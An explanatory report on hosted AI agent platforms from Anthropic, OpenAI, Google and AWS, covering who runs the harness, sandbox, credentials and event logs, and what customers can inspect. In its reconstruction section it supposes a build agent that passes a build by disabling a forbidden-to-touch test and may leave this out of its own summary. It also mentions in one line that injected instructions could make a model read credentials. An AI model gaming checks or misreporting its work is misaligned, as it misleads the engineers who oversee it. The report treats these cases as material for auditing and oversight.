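# Hosted agent platforms from AI developers: who controls the agent

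## What is a hosted agent platform?

A hosted agent platform is a service in which an AI developer supplies a model and also runs agents built on it for other organisations. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over many steps. For example, it might read a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next step. A firm that wanted an agent used to buy access to a model and write the surrounding software itself. On a hosted platform, the firm provides a task and some settings, and the developer operates most of the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google opened services of this kind to outside developers in 2026, and Amazon offers one that it built with OpenAI.

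A hosted agent platform involves three parties. The provider is the AI developer that makes the model and runs the platform. The customer is the organisation that sets up and uses an agent. End users are the people the agent serves or takes instructions from, and they may be the customer's own staff.

### An agent that fixes a broken build

Software teams keep their code in a shared repository. Whenever somebody changes the code, an automatic process called the build assembles the program and runs its tests. If the build fails, somebody has to find out why, which is tedious and often routine work. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) lists fixing broken builds first among the critical jobs that agents now take on.

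Suppose a company's build fails overnight because an outside library's developers renamed a function, and an engineer asks the company's agent to repair it. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run anything itself. It first outputs a tool call, a structured request to run the build and return the errors. A separate program, the harness, receives the request, has the command executed and returns the output to the model. The next tool calls open the faulty file, search the web for the library's release notes, edit two lines and run the build again. The harness repeats this cycle, called the loop, until the model makes no more calls or something else ends the run. Long jobs also depend on the harness to recover when a command hangs. And because a model can read only so much text at once, the harness has to shorten the history as it grows, which engineers call compaction.

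The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds a copy of the code, so a mistaken deletion there damages only the copy. The repository itself, the team's ticketing system and its chat are outside the sandbox. The agent can reach them through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. The agent uses an MCP connection to the repository to open a pull request, a proposed change that an engineer can review and merge into the shared code. Opening a pull request requires a credential, and the company may want to decide beforehand whether to allow it. A permission policy is a setting that determines whether a tool call runs, waits for approval or goes to the platform for a judgement.

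A session is one run of the agent, with its own history and state. The event log is the stored record of the session's messages, tool calls and results. A memory store keeps some notes after the session ends, such as "Keep this library below version 4", so that later runs can read them. Next month that note could save an hour, or it could mislead the agent if the team has since moved to version 5.

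Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* and OpenAI's *Agents API* both build on the same four concepts (agent, environment, session, events), but they use "agent" differently from this report. Both define an agent as a saved configuration of model, instructions and tools, and call the thing that acts on the company's code a session.

### How the loop moved to the provider

When Anthropic opened its Claude models to developers in 2023, the programming interface took a prompt and returned a completion. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes this arrangement as one request and one model turn, after which the customer's application decides what happens next. The provider decides how the model behaves only within that turn. The company with the broken build therefore has to write the loop that calls the model. If the model proposes deleting a configuration file,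 the company's own code determines whether that happens, on which machine, and with access to which passwords.

AI developers began hosting some of an agent's tools before they hosted the agent loop. In 2025 OpenAI released the Responses API with built-in web search, file search and computer use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK* described this as a way to avoid several outside integrations. Customers who used it no longer had to choose or connect a search service.

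The next step was a software kit. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 and repackaged the harness inside it as the Claude Agent SDK so that customers could build other agents on it. OpenAI had an open-source Agents SDK. With a kit, the customer gives up much of the design of the loop, including when to shorten the history, how to execute tool calls, and how to pass subtasks to subordinate agents. The customer still runs the agent, though. The kit is ordinary software on the customer's machines, so the customer can keep using an old version, add its own check before each command, or kill the process. The customer also remains responsible for the operational work, which Anthropic lists as hosting, session storage, a workspace for files, isolation, credentials and tracing. For the build agent, that means keeping a process alive for hours, preventing the generated code from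 reading the repository password, and keeping a record to consult if the agent does something odd.

With a hosted service, the provider also operates the agent. The customer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the loop on its own infrastructure. OpenAI divides the work in nearly the same way: it manages sessions, orchestration, compaction and recovery, while the customer's application provides tools and chooses where they run. The company now sends one request and receives a stream of events. It no longer decides when the harness condenses the first two hours of debugging, and therefore which details the model can no longer see. It also doesn't decide how the harness recovers from a failed step or when the provider revises it.

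The customer also gives up sole custody of the session history. With both services, the provider stores session state so that a run can pause and resume. The customer can delete it, but neither service qualifies for zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider, with stated exceptions, does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. This may matter more than anything about the loop to a company whose build logs contain proprietary code.

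The customer still writes the instructions, picks the model and the tools, and can redirect or interrupt a run in progress. Since 2023, the work of running agents has mostly moved from customers to AI developers, but customers can take some of it back. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes three options for the agent's working environment: none, a sandbox that OpenAI hosts, or one that the customer hosts and connects to OpenAI's harness. Anthropic went further on 12 November 2026 with a private beta in which the customer also runs the harness and manages the credentials and session history, while requests to the model still go to Anthropic, a cloud company or the customer's own gateway. Anthropic said that agents had begun to work unattended on code and internal systems, and that some teams wanted the whole service inside their own environment for that work.

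### The main platforms

OpenAI's Frontier came first, on 5 February 2026, and is the hardest to classify. OpenAI (2026) presented it as a way for large companies to manage many agents, including ones from other vendors, with access to shared business data and a separate identity and permissions for each agent. The agents can run on local machines, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers, so hosting by OpenAI is optional. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* described the launch as an attempt to compete with Anthropic and Google, which had stronger reputations among business customers.

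Claude Managed Agents, which entered public beta on 8 April 2026, fits the definition of a hosted platform much more closely. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* lists the price as the usual rates for tokens (the fragments of text that providers bill for) plus $0.08 for each hour a session is actively running. A build repair with half an hour of runtime would add four cents to the token charges, and an agent active around the clock for a 30-day month would add $57.60. Tokens are therefore presumably the larger expense for most jobs.

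Amazon's cloud division, AWS, followed on 28 April with a managed agent service on Bedrock, its marketplace for models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced the service alongside OpenAI's models and its coding agent, Codex. The service combines OpenAI's models and the Codex harness with AgentCore, Amazon's own platform for running agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* promises that both the agent's runtime and the model's computation stay inside AWS. The provider's role is therefore divided between OpenAI, which makes the model, and AWS, which runs the agent. Customers can also use AgentCore without OpenAI, with any model or framework, which is closer to using a software kit on rented machines. By December the managed service was in public preview, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6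 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026).

Google began offering Deep Research, a ready-made research agent, in December 2025. On 19 May 2026, it gave customers access to the underlying infrastructure (Çevik and Schmid, *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API*, 2026). One request starts Google's Antigravity agent in a temporary Linux environment on Google's servers, and customers adapt the agent with instructions and skills written in plain text files. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record a preview for business customers on the same day. In July, Google added background runs, connections to remote MCP servers, support for customers' own functions and a way to renew credentials during a session (PPC Land, *Google lets Gemini agents run background tasks without breaking connections*, 2026).

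OpenAI's nearest counterpart to Anthropic's platform, the Agents API, arrived last. It opened to all developers in public beta on 10 September (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI hosts the same Codex harness that Amazon uses, at no added fee.

| Platform | Opened | Latest announced status | Charge for running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | 5 February 2026 | Limited set of customers, wider release promised within months (February 2026) | No price in the launch post |
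| Claude Managed Agents | 8 April 2026 | Beta (November 2026) | $0.08 per active session-hour, plus tokens |
| Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI | 28 April 2026 | Public preview (December 2026) | No price on the product page |
| Managed Agents in the Gemini API (Google) | 19 May 2026 | Preview (May 2026) | No price in the launch post |
| OpenAI Agents API | 10 September 2026 | Public beta (September 2026) | No added fee; tokens, tools and hosted sandboxes at standard rates |

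None of these notices announces general availability, the stage at which software vendors normally commit to stable terms.

### The commercial case

One reason providers give customers for handing over the agent loop is the work of building it. In its launch post, Anthropic describes months of infrastructure work, including sandboxing, saved checkpoints, credential management, permissions and tracing, before a customer ships anything its users can see. Google makes the same argument. So does OpenAI (2026) for its joint service with Amazon, saying it wants teams to spend their time making agents useful and leave the infrastructure to the platform.

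It is easy to believe that this work exists, given what even the build agent needs, but it is less clear how much of it a platform saves, because the figures are vendors' claims. Anthropic's headline claim is "10x faster", which it supports with customer testimonials about weeks in place of months. Its own tests measured task success and response time, not development time. In one, on generating structured files, the platform raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. In another, the wait for the first word of a response fell by roughly 60% in the median case and by over 90% in the slowest cases. The obvious explanation for the shorter wait is that the model can start before its sandbox has finished loading. OpenAI quotes a customer whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on that customer's own measure. None of these figures comes from a fair test, which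 would compare similar teams building the same agent with and without a platform.

The other reason is that a harness goes out of date. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the limit of the text it could hold. Its engineers called this "context anxiety" and changed the harness to clear the context and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they describe, did not have this habit, so the resets only added overhead. A company running its own harness would have had to discover this for itself. On a hosted platform, the provider can make the correction for everyone, but the build agent may then start to behave differently even though the company has changed nothing.

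InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a Platform to Build, Deploy, and Manage AI Agents* quotes a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who drew the opposite lesson. The commenter asked why a firm would tie its automation to the vendor of one component when models change so fast, and preferred a control layer that favours no vendor. The better choice probably depends on whether a firm expects to stay with one model family. Retuning by the provider is useful to a firm that does, but a harness fitted to one family is a drawback for a firm that wants to switch whenever a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic concedes that a custom loop makes sense for agents that need full customisation.

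### Four kinds of control

"Control" over the build agent covers four powers: to see, to limit, to undo and to change. A customer can have one without the others, so they are worth distinguishing.

The power to see is the ability to find out what the agent is doing or has done. For example, an engineer may want to review every command the agent ran overnight. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains how a customer can look up a session and inspect its turns, tool calls and subagents.

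Limiting an agent means narrowing or blocking an action before it takes effect, which even a complete log cannot do. The company could let the sandbox connect only to the library's download site; OpenAI lets customers restrict a hosted sandbox to a list of between one and 100 exact host names. The company could also set a permission policy that holds every pull request for approval, or an engineer could interrupt the run. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) described another means, announced by AWS in December 2026, which gives every agent and subagent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

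If a limit fails or nobody set one, the company may have to undo what the agent did. It can delete the sandbox's copy of the code without harm. It can also reverse a merged change, though this is harder if colleagues have already built on it. But if the agent has published a faulty package and strangers have downloaded it, nobody can retrieve the downloaded copies. The company can then only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be erased, such as refunding a payment or, in this case, publishing a corrected package and a warning.

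On a hosted platform, the customer and the provider share the power to change the agent's future behaviour. The company can rewrite the instructions, choose another model or correct the note about version 4, while the provider can revise the harness. OpenAI has published the source code of the Codex harness, so the company's engineers can study how it handles their build agent's tool calls, but OpenAI operates and maintains the copy that runs their sessions.

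## Which parts of the agent run with the provider and which with the customer?

An agent on a hosted platform consists of several programs and data stores, which can run on different companies' machines. A customer needs no one's permission to inspect or switch off the parts that run on its own machines, so its control over the agent depends a good deal on where each part runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company divided up its service and why its first design, which kept everything together, went wrong.

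### Why one container failed

Anthropic first put each agent's harness, sandbox and event log in a single container, an isolated package of software with its own files and processes. This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and nobody had to design connections between separate services. For the build agent, the loop, the copy of the code and the history of the repair would all have been in that container.

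If a container failed, the session was lost with it, and if one stopped responding, Anthropic's staff had to get it working again. Engineers call a server that must not be lost a "pet", as opposed to interchangeable "cattle". Faults were also hard to diagnose, because staff could only see the stream of events, and a bug in the harness, a dropped packet and a failed container all looked the same there. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. But the container often held user data too, so in practice Anthropic could not debug it.

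The design also assumed that everything the agent worked on was in its container. Customers who wanted the agent to use systems in their virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud company's network, had to either connect their network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves. Every session had to wait while its container copied the repository, started up and fetched pending events, even if the agent would not use any files. The code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker's hidden instruction might lead the model to read them.

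Anthropic's solution was to separate the model and harness, which its engineers call the "brain", from the sandbox and other tools, which they call the "hands", and to keep the event log apart from both. The parts communicate through a few fixed commands, so Anthropic can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The engineers took the idea from operating systems, where a program uses the same `read()` command for a 1970s disk and a modern solid-state drive.

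### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the build has failed again and the company uses the fully hosted version of the platform. Each session there gets a fresh Linux container as its sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. A command to run the build then travels as follows:

1. The harness reads the session's history from the event log and sends the model as much of it as the model needs and can hold.
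2. The model outputs a call to the command-line tool, with the build command as the input.
3. The platform records the call as an event, along with what the permission policy decided. If the policy requires approval, the session pauses until the customer answers.
4. The harness passes the tool's name and input to the sandbox with the command `execute(name, input)`. If the session has no sandbox yet, the harness first requests one with `provision({resources})`.
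5. The sandbox runs the build and returns the output as a string of text.
6. The harness writes the output to the log as another event and includes it in its next request to the model.

The commands come from Anthropic's account of the redesign, and Anthropic's *Reference* lists the call and its result as separate event types. The separation matters for recovery because a crash can happen between the two.

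The harness only sends a name and input and gets text back, so it works the same way whether the other end is a container, a phone or, in Anthropic's example, a Pokémon emulator. One harness can also use several sandboxes. Anthropic originally gave each agent a single container, partly because earlier models could not handle several environments and decide where to send each piece of work.

Some tools run outside the sandbox. If the build agent opens a pull request through MCP, the call goes through a proxy, which fetches the credential from a vault that neither the sandbox nor the harness can read. A customer can also define a custom tool, a function that runs in the customer's own software. The platform publishes the call, waits for that software to return a result, and then continues the session. So even on the fully hosted version, the most consequential step may run on the customer's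 own machines.

The event log also holds more than the model sees. Compaction removes older messages from the model's view, but the log keeps them, and the harness can later fetch any stretch of the log with `getEvents()`. If the build agent needs the exact wording of an error from three hours ago, the harness can still fetch it even if the summary left it out. Anthropic guarantees only that the log is durable and available to read. It left the harness to control what the model sees, because it could not predict what future models would need.

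### What happens when a part fails

If a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, much as it would report a missing file. If the model retries the command, the harness has a new container built from a standard recipe, so nobody at Anthropic has to repair the old one.

The new container may be missing some of what was in the old one. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the platform saves the sandbox's files and installed packages when a session goes idle, meaning that the agent has finished its turn or is waiting for an answer. The page doesn't mention saving during a turn. If the build agent's container fails two hours into a turn, the agent's edits from that turn may be lost. The log still contains the calls that made the edits, so the model could repeat them, but that takes time and tokens.

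A harness crash is easier to recover from, because nothing in the harness has to be saved. A new harness starts with `wake(sessionId)`, retrieves the event log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event, so the customer does not have to restart the job. The platform automatically retries after temporary errors and notifies the customer by adding an event to the stream. If it cannot recover, it ends the session.

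A company that runs its own loop has to arrange all this itself. Anthropic explains that with the Agent SDK, each running agent is a long-lived process tied to a working directory and session files on disk. If the company puts this process in the same container as the code it works on, the run ends if the container fails, as in Anthropic's first design. Anthropic notes that the SDK can also save session state to external storage, so the company can build similar recovery if it is willing to maintain it.

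### How recovery could repeat a payment

Resuming from the last logged event works as long as the log matches what has happened outside it, but the two may differ briefly during each tool call.

Suppose an agent has to pay a $500 invoice through a payment service. The harness logs the call and sends the request, and the service pays the invoice. Then the harness crashes before logging the result. Its replacement reads the log and finds a call with no result. The log would look the same if the first harness had crashed before sending the request, so it doesn't show whether the invoice was paid.

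| | Crash before the request goes out | Crash after the service has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Last event in the log | Call to pay invoice 1182 | Call to pay invoice 1182 |
| Paid so far | $0 | $500 |
| Total if the new harness repeats the call | $500 (correct) | $1,000 (paid twice) |
| Total if it does not repeat the call | $0 (unpaid) | $500 (correct) |

Neither rule is right in both cases, and the log alone is not enough to tell which case applies. This is an inference from Anthropic's published design, not a reported incident. Anthropic's account of the redesign does not specify what a new harness does with an unanswered call. The harness might repeat the call, or report an error and let the model decide what to do next.

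The standard remedy is for the payment service to recognise duplicates. The caller attaches an identifier called an idempotency key to its request, and the service stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome and sends no more money.

Each tool call's event ID would work as the key if the new harness sent the same call again. But if the harness reports an error and the model responds with a new call, that call has a new ID, and the service treats it as a new payment. A key based on the invoice number works in both cases, although it would also block a legitimate second instalment on the same invoice, so the company would have to number its instalments.

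The same problem can occur if a sandbox's container fails after a command has taken effect, because the model then receives an error for something that worked. A careful model would look up the invoice before trying again, but relying on that seems unwise when the payment service can do the check.

Duplicate requests do little harm in most of the build agent's work. Running the tests twice wastes a few minutes, and some package registries refuse a second upload of the same version. The danger is in tools that act on the same request twice, such as an email system or a payment service without idempotency keys.

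In its three pages on the redesign, the event stream and the event types, Anthropic does not promise that a tool call will take effect only once. The nearest thing to a guarantee concerns custom tools. If the customer's software sends a second result for the same call, Anthropic accepts it, but it has no effect on the session. But by then the software may already have carried out the action twice, for example by making the same payment again. The list of event types mentions automatic retries after temporary errors but does not specify whether a retry can repeat a tool call.

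Customers can protect themselves better against duplicate payments with a custom tool, because they write the code that makes the payment. When their software reconnects to a paused session, it receives the IDs of the calls that still need an answer. If the software crashed after paying, it will receive the same ID again and can use it as the idempotency key for the payment service. A new call from the model would still have a new ID, so the customer would also need the invoice number to catch a duplicate.

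### Moving the sandbox to the customer

Once the harness no longer needed the sandbox beside it, the sandbox could run on the customer's own machines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced this option, called self-hosted sandboxes, in May 2026. The customer runs the tools, while Anthropic runs the agent loop, manages context and recovers from errors.

According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, when the company starts a session, Anthropic puts it in a queue. On the company's side, a program called a worker checks the queue, claims the session and downloads what the agent needs, including copies of its memory stores. When the model requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and posts the result back. Because the worker makes only outgoing connections, the company does not have to open its firewall to Anthropic. If no worker is available, the session waits in the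 queue.

The agent works on a copy of the repository that the customer holds, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. When the agent opens a file, the file's text is a tool output, so Anthropic's servers receive every file the agent reads and the output of every command. The event log keeps both until the customer deletes the session. The announcement's claim that files and repositories do not leave the customer's perimeter is therefore true of the repository as a whole, but not of the files the agent reads. A company that adopts this arrangement because its code must stay on its own systems has probably misunderstood it.

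The customer also takes on work that Anthropic does under the fully hosted arrangement. Anthropic's *Security model* makes Anthropic responsible for the integrity of sessions and the queue, and for keeping customers separate from one another. The customer has to secure the sandbox, restrict its network access, protect the worker's key and clean up leftover copies of data. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox, so it will not detect whether an attacker has tampered with the software in it.

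Customers who host their own sandboxes are responsible for isolating them. In the simplest setup in the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the worker runs the agent's commands directly in a folder on the host machine. A customer that wants a fresh, separate environment for each session, which the fully hosted version provides, has to configure one. Anthropic also warns customers to keep their main Claude key off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it there.

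A customer can use a "self-hosted" sandbox without owning the machines. At launch, Anthropic named Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel as companies that could run the sandbox for the customer. Another outside company then holds the files instead of Anthropic, and the customer still depends on Anthropic to run the loop.

The queue can also cause an action to be repeated. Anthropic leases each session to a worker, which keeps the lease by sending a regular signal. Anthropic's *Record Heartbeat* lets the worker make each signal conditional on the previous one, presumably so that two workers cannot both renew the same lease. If a worker stops responding, another can take over its session, and one of the sample programs from June sets the wait at two seconds. If the first worker paid the invoice but lost its connection before posting the result, the second could find the call still unanswered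 and pay the invoice again. This is also an inference, and the remedy is the same.

### Moving the harness, the log and the credentials

The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reported in May that orchestration would stay on Anthropic's servers and that the company was not handing over full control of the agent. This was accurate until November, when Anthropic opened the private beta of its self-hosted service. Customers must request access through their Anthropic contact.

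Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* lists three things that the customer now operates: the Managed Agents server, a PostgreSQL database that holds the session history, and the workers, where agents run commands and edit files. Customers can also keep credentials in their own secrets manager. Developers write agents for much the same programming interface as in the hosted version, so an agent built for that version should in principle need little change, although Anthropic promises only that the core of the interface is the same.

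The model runs outside the customer's network even when the harness runs inside it. Each time the harness needs the model's next step, it sends a request to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. A customer that routes all these requests through its own server, called a gateway, could presumably record or filter them.

The prompts contain more than the engineer's instructions. The model can only act on a tool result that it receives as text, so the harness has to include the results in what it sends. Suppose the build agent opens a file containing the company's secret pricing formula:

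- On the fully hosted version, Anthropic holds the agent's copy of the whole repository, and the formula also enters the event log on Anthropic's servers.
- With a self-hosted sandbox, the repository stays with the customer, but the formula still reaches Anthropic and enters the same log.
- With the self-hosted service, the repository and the log both stay with the customer, but the formula leaves the network inside a request to the model.

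The main advantage of the self-hosted service, then, is that it allows zero data retention, which the other two arrangements rule out. According to Anthropic, a customer that already has a zero-data-retention contract with Anthropic can apply it to the service's requests, as it would to any other call to the model. If the requests go to a cloud company, the customer would presumably have to check that company's terms. Anthropic's documentation makes no exception for the self-hosted service under HIPAA, the American law on health data, and lists every part of Managed Agents as ineligible.

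A customer that keeps its own records also has to keep the service running. If the harness fails, a new one can resume from the last event in the log, which is now in the customer's database. If that database fails and the company has no backup, the sessions are presumably lost, since Anthropic should have no copy of the history. Help Net Security adds that the customer has to patch and configure the server, the database and the firewall. A bank with a large operations team may barely notice the extra work, but for a company of ten people it could outweigh the benefit of buying a platform.

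### The arrangements side by side

The first four rows of the table cover the ways to run an agent on Anthropic's models, and the remaining rows cover services from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. "Unconfirmed" marks a point not established from those three companies' published descriptions.

| Arrangement | Harness | Sandbox | Credentials | Event log | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own loop | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud company |
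| Claude Managed Agents, fully hosted (April 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's vault | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox (May 2026) | Anthropic | Customer, or a sandbox company it chooses | Anthropic's vault; the customer for secrets it gives its own tools | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted service (private beta, 12 November 2026) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud company |
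| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI, the customer or none | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Frontier, local runtime | Unconfirmed | Local machine | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, for its own models |
| OpenAI Frontier, enterprise-cloud runtime | Unconfirmed | Customer's cloud | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, for its own models |
| OpenAI Frontier, OpenAI-hosted runtime | OpenAI (probable) | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI, for its own models |
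| Google's Managed Agents API | Google | Google | Google, for those in the agent's settings | Unconfirmed | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI | AWS | AWS (probable) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AWS runs OpenAI's model |

OpenAI's Agents API is the closest match to Anthropic's first two hosted arrangements. In May, VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported that OpenAI had added local execution to its Agents SDK in April, but that existing approaches, including OpenAI's, did not separate the provider's agent loop from the customer's tools. The Agents API has offered that separation since September, so the two companies no longer differ on this.

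Frontier is harder to classify because OpenAI did not define "runtime" in its launch post. If the term includes the harness, OpenAI was already offering in February something like what Anthropic opened in November. If it means only where commands run, the enterprise-cloud option is closer to a self-hosted sandbox. The post also doesn't specify who keeps the session history or the credentials under any of the three options. A company considering Frontier for sensitive work would need the answer in writing, since "runs in your cloud" could mean either arrangement.

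Google's documentation is more specific about the sandbox than about the rest of the service. As of May 2026, Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* described a container that Google manages and an Antigravity harness that controls the agent loop. Google Cloud writes that agents can reason, plan and run commands in this container. This could mean that the harness runs inside the container, as in Anthropic's first design, or it could loosely describe the whole service. A harness inside the container would stop when the container did, which would affect recovery.

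The sandbox keeps its files between interactions but expires if unused for seven days. Several agents can share a sandbox if the customer gives them the same identifier, whereas Anthropic gives each session its own sandbox. Sharing makes it easy for one agent to continue another's work, but if one agent deletes a file by mistake, the others lose it too.

Because Amazon's service stays inside AWS, prompts don't have to go to OpenAI's own servers. Customers can also buy Claude Managed Agents through AWS, a different product whose similar description makes the two easy to confuse. AWS handles access and billing through the customer's existing account, but the agent still runs on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic notes some differences in features and session behavior.

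## Who can see what a hosted agent did?

On most hosted platforms, the provider keeps the main record of an agent's work because the harness writes the event log. Customers read this record with tools the provider supplies, which show the agent's actions in detail but much less about why it took them. The provider can usually read the record too, and sometimes keeps a copy after the customer has moved everything else in-house.

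### The records a customer can read

Anthropic stores each session's history on its servers, and a customer can download all of it. Anthropic's guide to the event stream lists event types for messages, the model's thinking, each tool call and its result, and the start and end of each request to the model. Every processed event includes the time Anthropic's server recorded it. A customer can also receive events live, but the stream only delivers events that occur after the connection opens. So a company that wants its own complete copy has to fetch the stored history whenever its connection drops and use the event IDs to discard duplicates.

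People who don't want to write code can use the console, Anthropic's website for developers. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer with a timeline of the session and a transcript grouped by model request. Selecting an event opens its raw data. Other tabs list how often each tool failed, which files the agent saved as outputs, and what the session changed in its memory stores. Only users with the Developer or Admin role can open the viewer, so a compliance officer or outside auditor needs one of those roles or must rely on a file a colleague has downloaded.

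The customer can also have the records sent to its own monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software is doing. Help Net Security points out that a security team can then see the agent's activity alongside everything else it monitors. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the export is in beta, and the receiving service's retention and access rules apply to the data once it arrives.

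OpenAI's Agents API offers much the same. Besides using the dashboard, customers can follow events live, list a session's saved items and export traces in an OpenTelemetry format. They can find out which subagent ran a command by looking up the command's turn. OpenAI warns that its token counts may be missing or change later, so they are a poor basis for disputing a bill.

It is unconfirmed whether Google's Managed Agents API and Amazon's joint service with OpenAI give customers an equally full history. A full history matters more with Google because several agents can share one sandbox there. If a file disappears, customers can't tell from the sandbox alone which agent deleted it. Amazon plans to give each agent and subagent its own verifiable identity, which should make it easier to tell which one took an action, at least when the action requires a credential.

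### Reconstructing a night's work

Suppose the build agent finishes at 3 a.m. with a passing build and an open pull request. In the morning, an engineer notices that the agent got the build to pass by switching off a failing test.

On Anthropic's platform, she can establish most of the facts in a few minutes. The transcript shows the test failing, the edit that disabled it, the second build passing, and the MCP call that opened the pull request, including the description the agent wrote for her colleagues. The list of tool failures might show that the agent tried twice to reach the library's website. She can also check whether the agent saved a note recommending that later sessions disable failing tests, and delete it.

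An engineer reading the log can see the agent's tool calls, but not everything that happened inside them. If the agent ran a script that downloaded 40 packages and then printed "done", the log contains only the command and the word "done". OpenAI's platform also doesn't report whether it has cut a long output short, so if she searches the output for a warning and finds none, she can't tell whether the warning never appeared or was cut.

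It is harder still to find out why the agent disabled the test. Suppose the repository's contributor guide forbids disabling tests without permission. The agent read the guide at 1 a.m., and the harness compacted the history at 2 a.m. An event in the log marks the compaction, so the engineer knows it happened between the reading and the edit. But none of the event types that Anthropic listed in April 2026 contains the full text of a request to the model. Without that text, she may be unable to tell whether the model could still see the rule.

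If the rule was still in the model's context, the model did not follow it, and she might try another model or require approval for changes to tests. If compaction had removed the rule, the better remedy is to put it in the agent's standing instructions.

Anthropic recommends adding a line to those instructions telling the agent to summarise what it did and found. The summary would help the engineer find the right part of a long transcript. But the agent writes the summary itself, and may not mention disabling the test if it saw nothing wrong with doing so.

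### What stays out of view

The table shows how much customers of each platform can see of four less visible parts of the process. "Unconfirmed" marks points not confirmed by the companies' published descriptions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the harness | Design described, code not offered | Published | Unconfirmed | Published by OpenAI; Amazon's changes unconfirmed |
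| Exact text sent to the model | Compaction marked; full text not among the April event types | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| The model's reasoning | Thinking content; completeness unconfirmed | Number of reasoning tokens; text unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Grounds for an automated permission decision | Judgement recorded; reasons unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

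Published source code is less useful to a reviewer who doesn't know which version ran. OpenAI runs its own copy of the Codex harness, so a reviewer needs to know which version handled the session in question. Anthropic supplies the server for its self-hosted service as packaged software. The customer may not be able to read the source, but it can record which version was running at a given time and when its staff installed the next one.

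Anthropic also emits the model's thinking as a separate kind of event, but its guide does not specify whether the text is complete or shortened. Even the complete text would not establish why the agent acted, because models sometimes leave out things that influenced them. If the build agent's thinking includes "this test is obsolete", the engineer can check whether that is true, but she can't be sure that this belief caused the edit.

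When a permission policy lets the platform decide whether to allow tool calls, a field described in Anthropic's *Events* records the server's decision on each one. A decision without reasons would confirm that the platform allowed a call, but would not help the customer predict what the platform will allow next time.

Customers of the self-hosted service may not even know which model answered a request. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), a Dutch technology writer's reading of Anthropic's documentation, reports that if a safety filter declines a request to the Claude API, another Claude model may answer it. Anthropic chooses the substitute, which may be less capable. Nothing alerts customers to the change, so they find out only by reading the session afterwards. They can turn substitution off, and those that compare models or have to explain individual decisions probably should.

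A customer that needs the exact text sent to the model can either write its own loop or use the self-hosted service and send every request through its own gateway, which could save a copy before passing the request on. The engineer could then open the request that preceded the edit and look for the rule about tests. The Agent SDK is a partial alternative that lets the customer run the harness and export its traces, metrics and logs to any compatible system, according to Anthropic's guide to monitoring the SDK.

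### What the provider can read

Unless the customer runs the whole service, Anthropic keeps the transcript, including any password a script printed, until the customer deletes it. Anthropic promises not to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. If its automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It may also keep data where the law requires it. Both exceptions apply even under zero data retention.

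Some of the provider's features also depend on reading transcripts. Anthropic's Dreaming feature, for example, goes through past sessions on a schedule, looks for patterns and edits the agent's memory stores. A customer's old logs can therefore affect how the agent behaves later.

The self-hosted service stores the transcript in the customer's database. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, cites Anthropic's documentation for the claim that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. Anthropic then sees what the agent does through the requests to the model, if the customer sends them to the Claude API. Each request includes the conversation so far and the tool results.

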